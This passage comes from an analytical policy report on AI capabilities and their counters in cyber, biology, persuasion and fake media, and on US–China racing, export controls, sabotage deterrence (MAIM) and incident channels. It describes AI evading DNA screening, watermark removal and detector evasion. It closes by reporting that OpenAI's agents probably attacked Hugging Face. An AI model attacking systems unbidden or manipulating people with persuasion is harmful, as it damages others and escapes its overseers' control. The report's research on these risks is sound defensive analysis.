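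Nobody has measured where real software lies on the curve. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked other teams' servers while defending their own. When only defences that kept the service running counted, the gap between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers, but every team in the contests was actively defending. The scholar Rebecca Slayton, in a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns against assuming a single balance between attack and defence for all of cyberspace, since the balance depends on who is attacking whom and why. Firefox may already be on the part of the curve that favours defenders, since it gets weekly updates and its engineers now find fewer and subtler flaws.

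Many other organisations do little to defend themselves. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think many such companies assumed, often correctly, that no skilled attacker would bother with them. AI is making attacks cheaper, so that assumption is getting riskier every year. Even organisations that want to use AI for defence may have to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes it hard for critical sectors to adopt them, while attackers can use whatever works.

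## Do these responses work outside computer security?

In software, the model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, the fix can reach users within days, and attacks usually leave traces. AI could also help people make biological weapons, persuade others or fake videos, but defenders have fewer advantages in these areas.

| Capability | Does having it produce the counter? | How fast can the counter reach everyone? | Can defenders see an attack? |
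|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Often | Days for products that update themselves, years or never for some others | Often, if somebody is watching |
| Designing pathogens | Partly, since AI can help design tests and vaccines | Months to years | Usually only after people fall ill |
| Persuasion | Partly, since AI can argue the other side | No reliable way to deliver it | Rarely, because a private chat looks ordinary |
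| Faking images, sound and video | Partly, since fakes can train detectors | Weeks for software, longer for platforms to adopt it | The fake is visible, but people may not recognise it |

### Where a counter can act

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, separate two ways of reducing harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what models are able to do or who gets them. Society can also adapt, which means reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Adaptation can work at three points:

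- Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly, for example through the threat of punishment.
- Defence makes the harmful use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage after it has succeeded.

One example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to its files. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

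The framework is a way to think of possible counters, but Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any particular one would work. They also don't estimate how long each would take to put in place, and in biology these delays are the main problem.

### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

A biological design can spread as a file, like an exploit, but somebody then has to make the organism. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps with this. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,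 without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, so AI made no detectable difference. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

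The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Participants had access to models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on planning that needs only a computer. At one planning stage, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as successful, but only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Bad advice therefore probably caused some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

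Newer evidence comes only from work at a computer, and it is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biosecurity tasks than novices with only the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam with Kimi K3 as planning aids for novices and concluded that neither helped materially. That trial was very small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection was assessing the risk of releasing its own model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

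*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The need for know-how across a whole industry delayed Britain's atomic bomb, but a small laboratory needs much less. Still, 144 of the 153 novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed to complete the core sequence, even with simplified work and a fully equipped laboratory.

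### How long do biological counters take?

Many researchers order DNA from companies that make it. Companies that screen their orders check each one for dangerous sequences and investigate the customer if they find any. Gammack, who works for such a company, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the American system is largely voluntary and that a competitor who skips the checks may win the order. FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for a legal requirement to screen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it in June 2026, along with DNA manufacturers.

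The US government has so far adopted DNA screening rules for only some buyers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued a screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that use approved software to screen every order above a minimum length. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could still spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

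The covid-19 pandemic shows how long the other countermeasures can realistically take. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and researchers in Berlin had a test within days. But the first American test kits were faulty, and the United States could not test widely until March. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine nine weeks after the genome was published. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December. By the end of 2021 more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

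| Counter | Time to a usable version | Time to wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Exists already | October 2027 for federally funded American buyers, about 2030 for most suppliers if the target holds |
| Test for a new disease | Days | About two months in the United States in 2020 |
| Vaccine | Almost 11 months | Nearly two years, and longer in poor countries |
| Masks and respirators | Exist already | Days from a stockpile, many months if factories have to expand |

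AI would have done little to speed up the covid vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days, and most of the delay came from trials, manufacturing and delivery. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat. Even if they met it, factories would have to make billions of doses.

Two of these counters avoid much of the delay. Governments can buy respirators in advance because they work even against unidentified airborne diseases. Makers of screening programs can update them like other software. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. The researchers waited to publish until the programs' makers had prepared a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

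Defenders may also get little warning. Replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution points out that biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear programmes, which have large, distinctive sites. An infected person can pass on a disease before anyone notices an outbreak. It may then be hard to find out who was responsible. Homeland Security Newswire summarises a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI could design agents that existing methods cannot trace. The Newswire also lists a company, Radical Numerics, which claims that its model can recognise AI-engineered pathogens.

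### Can anything counter a persuasive AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who persuade well. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in percentage points, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

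| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, who chose the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

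The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. The participants were also paid to hold a long conversation, and many people would stop reading outside an experiment. A campaign would therefore need to reach people repeatedly, close to when they vote or pay.

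Training people to argue better seems to be a weak counter. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement of one point could have been due to chance. Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A messaging platform could impose such limits on automated accounts that it recognises. But a slowed AI also seemed more human to participants, and it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

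Labels disclosing AI authorship look less promising. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some readers that the author was an AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing. Most people believed the label, but it did not make the messages less persuasive. These were single messages, so a label might matter more in a long conversation. General warnings about false claims may not help much either, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had made things up.

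The evidence is better for having AI advocates argue opposing sides. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2026 they reported that a model could also talk people into such beliefs, and that a corrective conversation with an AI reversed the change. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at persuading people of conspiracy theories. A developer can impose that rule on its own service, but users of an open-weight model can remove it.

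The same capability can therefore be used as a defense, but only for people who agree to a second conversation. Costello's participants were in an experiment, whereas someone a fraudster has persuaded to send money has no particular reason to consult another AI first. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides of a political campaign use the same company's model, the company could influence the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

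### Why do detectors fall behind new fakes?

A detector of fake media is usually a model trained on real and fake examples. It learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as unnatural textures or lips that don't quite match the speech. A new generator makes different errors, so the detector may miss its output until somebody retrains it. Compressing a video for social media can also erase the traces. And anyone with a copy of the detector can adjust a generator until the detector classifies its fakes as real.

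In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online during 2024. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older benchmarks. A drop of that size would leave a nearly perfect detector doing about as well as guessing. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic experts.

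Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but flags 5% of the genuine videos. It flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos, so about 15% of the videos it flags are fake.

Provenance marking identifies a file's origin from information added to the file, rather than from its appearance. In one method, a camera or AI generator attaches a signed record of where the file came from, and later changes to the file make the signature invalid. In another, the generator hides a pattern, called a watermark, in the image or sound. Neither method loses accuracy just because generators become more realistic. A signature can also help a journalist show that a photograph is genuine, which a detector cannot do reliably.

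But a missing mark doesn't prove that content is real, since people can remove marks or use a generator that never adds them. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner at the University of Waterloo presented a tool that removed watermarks from AI images more than half the time, without knowing how the watermarks worked. Marks also help users only if platforms display the information. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

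Some defences work even if nobody recognises the fake. A bank employee who gets a call from a familiar voice asking for a transfer can hang up and ring the person's usual number. Remedies for public deception are slower. Bernardi and colleagues mention rerunning an election as an extreme case. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 over an alleged covert online campaign, and the country voted again five months later.

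### Is defender-first access a special case?

Just Security calls defender-first access "uniquely effective" for cyber risks, because people can use automated flaw-finding to patch software almost as readily as to attack it. Other dangers, it argues, may need other responses. Commey's formula illustrates the difference. In the earlier example with a five-month adversary and a six-month window, software defenders who needed two months had a 70% chance of finishing in time. If defenders need 11 months instead, the time a covid vaccine took to reach authorisation, then μ is about 1.09 a year and

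P = 1.09/3.49 × (1 − e^(−1.745)) ≈ 0.26

This may be too pessimistic, because an adversary with the model would still have to make the pathogen. It may also be too optimistic, because defenders cannot start on a vaccine until they know or correctly guess which pathogen they will face.

The case for treating software as unique is weaker than these numbers suggest. Most of the flaws that Project Glasswing reported to open-source maintainers had no recorded fix after seven months, so software defenders do not reliably patch at scale either. Early access can also work in other fields if a few organisations can install the countermeasure. The makers of DNA-screening programs updated them before Wittmann and colleagues published, and detector makers could retrain their products on a new generator's output before the generator is released. Britain is trying a broader version. Hindustan Times' *Silicon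 meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind plans to give it trusted access to its models. The lab could shorten the search for vaccines and medicines, but others will have to manufacture and deliver them.

For persuasion, it is unclear who the selected defenders would be. The whole public needs protection, and a government or party with early access could use the model to win people over.

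The case for withholding a dangerous skill altogether is stronger where early access helps less. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of viruses would also hinder students and scientists working on disease. Withholding also only buys time, which governments can use to obtain protection that does not depend on the model. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural pandemics.

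## When do states race, block or bargain instead?

A government that expects its patches or vaccines to come too late can try to change what its rival does. It can hurry to build the same capability, cut off the rival's supplies, threaten the rival's data centres or negotiate. Its choice depends largely on how far behind it is and how much it thinks it would lose if the rival built the capability first.

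### When a lagging state cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state's knowledge has three levels. In every round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology up to its level. A stronger version is more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of the state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one it understands better. After each round, each state has the same fixed chance of moving up a level. At the third level, the technology is safe and always works.

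A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*E* if it loses, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call *E* enmity. It lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

A simplified, single decision shows the main idea. Suppose a state is one level behind and will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance that nothing happens and it loses later anyway. Waiting is worth −*E*, and deploying is worth

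0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−*E*) = −0.1 − 0.7*E*

If *E* is 0.6, deploying is worth −0.52 and waiting −0.6, so the state deploys. If *E* is 0.3, deploying is worth −0.31 and waiting −0.3, so it waits. A weaker state, with a 2% chance of winning and the same 10% risk, would wait even if *E* were 0.6, because deploying would be worth −0.63.

The most dangerous follower is therefore hostile and fairly capable. If it catches up, it understands the technology better and can use the same modest version more safely. Two equally advanced hostile states can therefore be safer than a leader with a capable rival just behind. A gap is safer when the states are less hostile or the follower has little chance of winning, because the follower then holds back.

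In the model, safety research that slightly lowers the risk of disaster from deployment can also make a disaster more likely overall, because states may then deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. In an example with *E* at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17%.

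Stafford and colleagues assume that research costs nothing and moves at a fixed rate. They also assume that each state knows exactly how far the other has got, though real governments rarely do. When the model allows several outcomes, they focus on the least dangerous one.

### What states know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that last assumption. In their model, each state has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. If the state wins, *s* is the chance that it avoids a disaster. Safety comes at the expense of performance, *k* = *x* − *s*, and the first state wins with probability

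P = exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50.

Now suppose that the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *E*. If the leader is ahead in capability by a gap *G* and chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − *G*. That is worth about *s* − *G* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *E*)*s*. To stay ahead, the leader has to make overtaking unattractive, and the safest level that does so is

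*s* = *G*/*E*

or 1 if *G* is larger than *E*. The table uses a high enmity of 0.9.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a small lead is decisive, two hostile states that discover they are close will cut safety drastically. Secrecy can then be safer, since a capable state that cannot see its rival's progress assumes it is probably ahead and spends more on safety. In less decisive races, openness is safer because a state that learns it is far behind competes less, and close rivals gain too little from cutting corners. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is, passes about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

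The two models seem to disagree about close races. In the first, a state that is tied with its rival can wait, learn more and still hope to win safely. In the second, each state chooses its level of safety once and cannot wait. A close race is therefore more dangerous if governments think they have no time to wait.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged this belief. When the US learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is good evidence that fear of being behind speeds up a weapons programme, but weaker evidence about safety, because a larger arsenal does not show that the engineers cut corners.

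The United States and China have only partial knowledge of each other's AI, because anyone can test a released model but not one that a developer keeps to itself. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought China might well have very good models that it had not shown. In hacking, a lead of several months has not yet proved decisive, so both theoretical models suggest that neither side should accept much extra risk to gain one. They might still do so if their leaders expect a later lead to be permanent.

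### Cutting off chips and models

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. These controls are possible because companies in a few countries, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, dominate the supply chain outside China. The rules have changed several times, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed.

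Some buyers also get around the controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Buyers may not need to smuggle chips if they can use them through cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations that had sought to use restricted chips this way.

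In a model by Stafford and colleagues, controls that keep a rival far behind may persuade it to give up, but controls that keep a hostile rival only slightly behind may give it a reason to take risks. They also discuss the opposite policy, in which other countries help the lagging rival catch up so that it can be more careful. They recommend neither as a general rule and think reducing the hostility may work better.

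In June 2026, the US government blocked access to a finished product by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models. Later that month, according to Axios, the administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then withdrew the order.

A government can block a hosted model much faster than it can stop a trade in chips, because the developer only has to close accounts. But a ban on all foreign users also cuts off allies who want the model for defence. One security researcher told Axios that restrictions could leave defenders with fewer ways to see what attackers would soon be able to do. Other companies' models may also be able to replace the blocked one. That month, OpenAI loosened the limits on GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

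Washington has also threatened companies that copy American models. In the summer of 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, after Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry replied publicly that it would take "all necessary measures". The Next Web, summarising Bloomberg, cites unnamed people as saying that Chinese officials were preparing their own sanctions and might put American AI companies on a list of restricted firms.

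Such a penalty would barely hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China, but Beijing can retaliate elsewhere. In June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military, China put export controls on two American rare-earth companies. The sanctions Bessent mentioned could therefore harm American industries that have nothing to do with AI. The sanctions would also depend on proving distillation, which is hard to do in public.

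### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

A state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage may consider attacking the rival's AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could prevent anyone from seeking that advantage. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

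A country whose rival is building superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten the country's survival, so it would sabotage the project first. If every government understands this, none will try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

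They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would start by spying on the developer's staff and messages. It could then secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, and later openly hack data centres or their power plants. The next step would be physical attacks on the same targets, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and the last would be wider hostilities. They doubt that a developer could escape by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

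Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the standoff stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. It uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

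| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China's attacks then delay American development by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's rough guesses, but they show how many things have to go right.

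China would have to notice the danger in time. Delaney thinks its spies could probably follow American projects closely, but many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore know accurately what the research involved and still not recognize the danger.

The threat of attack also depends on the speed of progress, and works best when the leader pulls away over months or years. If the leader's models improved very quickly, the attack would come too late, and if they improved slowly, China could expect to keep up and would have little reason to attack.

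There is also no obvious moment to act, because a developer can add computing power a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries do not announce exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian drone, but Russia still has to be careful.

The biggest danger is escalation, because an attack on American soil might lead to retaliation and then to war between nuclear powers. China might decide that this risk was worse than falling behind. Secret sabotage is less risky, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. But if the developer blames its own engineers for a failed run, it will not know that anyone is threatening it. To deter the developer from trying again, the saboteur would have to reveal what it had done and give up the protection of secrecy.

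MAIM also conflicts with protecting model weights. Delaney points out that its supporters should not want developers to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, because that would keep foreign saboteurs out. Developers could stop at a level that keeps out criminals but not the most capable states. But a state that can sabotage a training run may also be able to steal the finished model.

Mythos Preview's lead was too short and too narrow to create the situation that MAIM is meant for.

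### Studying hostile tools in advance

Governments can also prepare for capabilities that no rival has shown yet. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) want the United States and its allies to investigate what the worst people could do with the most advanced AI. Testing commercial products covers only part of this, because a hostile state might train a model on data that companies don't have, for a purpose they wouldn't consider.

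They propose that one or more government institutions lead this work. Researchers would build and test dangerous models under strict security, then use what they learned to develop countermeasures, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens. The researchers would also learn what signs such a project leaves, so intelligence agencies would know what to look for abroad. Private companies would do much of the technical work, since governments cannot match their staff and computing power. But companies would be unlikely to start the project themselves, because it would earn them little and they lack the necessary secret intelligence.

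The Royal Navy's quick response to the German magnetic mine supports the idea, since the navy had already developed such mines itself. AISI and CAISI do some of this work for AI, but their published tests mostly cover models that companies built for their own purposes.

A government that builds hostile tools may lose them, as the NSA lost EternalBlue. Zelikow and colleagues expect this research to need SL5 protections, which are still in development. Foreign governments might also mistake the research for a weapons programme and start or speed up their own. Zelikow and colleagues suggest working with allies, which would reassure them but probably not China.

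### Reactions and restraint in China

Chinese companies were not part of Project Glasswing, though they use much of the software it covered. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April 2026, quotes China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC who thought this left the country at a serious disadvantage. Glasswing's members could use Mythos to find and fix flaws, while Chinese companies had to search for the same flaws on their own. The analysts expected attacks on China to become harder to detect as the capability spread.

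They were partly right. Chinese users can install public fixes for open-source software like anyone else, but they learn about the flaws later than the partners do.

Other Chinese commentators were surprisingly sympathetic. An opinion piece in GeekPark, a technology publication, defended Anthropic's decision not to release the model. An anonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first. Founder Park, which writes for entrepreneurs, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies it approved of. It also warned that if developers stopped selling access to the best models, followers could no longer distil them.

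None of these writers spoke for the government. The evidence that Chinese officials fear Mythos as an offensive weapon comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Their account is plausible, because Zhou Hongyi of 360 openly voiced the same fear, but it is not an official position.

Z.ai showed some restraint without any treaty. On 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios, the company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and claimed its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It released the weights at the end of the month, roughly on schedule.

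The delay was too short to protect many people, since companies usually take longer than two weeks to install even critical patches. But Z.ai accepted that hacking ability could be a reason to postpone a release, and Moonshot went further in November by leaving cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

### What could the two governments agree on?

Many nuclear treaties limited things that each side could count, such as missile launchers and bombers. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI does not suit this kind of arms control. A single model can write a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, and want Washington to deny it chips, tools and expertise instead. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section that makes the case about AI, from ideas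 developed in conversation with one of them.)

Counting chips would be more useful to a treaty than counting copies of a model, which would achieve little. Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on knowing where chips go, and a treaty could use the same information. If nobody can track chips well enough for a treaty, some will get past export controls too. Finding out what owners do with their chips is harder, because a count does not show it.

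Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the site was keeping to the agreed limits, though they admit this is speculative. Even with good inspections, an agreement to pause would have to allow for catch-up time, which nobody has measured.

Zelikow and colleagues are also sceptical about copying nuclear arms control, partly because companies control the technology and governments have not yet worked out what they need from an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the test ban of 1963. However, Zelikow and colleagues think the countries that supply AI hardware might be able to cooperate, and they would let China join a wider group to discuss shared safety problems.

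The US and Chinese governments have started with communication, which is easier to agree on than limits. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, they announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both official statements, which are almost identical. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council used "AI" and said it would take place in November.

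The United States and China can report AI accidents to each other without revealing their model weights or how many chips they have. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on their agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, notes that the White House did not say which incidents would count, what each side would share or when the channel would open.

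Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested reporting break-ins by AI agents to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and wants both leaders to hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit might already have achieved about as much as current relations allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

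On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which would go further than the September statements. He said they were still setting up the incident channel.

Triolo thinks both governments first need rules that make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Even then, a warning can arrive only after the company understands what happened. OpenAI says it found out on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.
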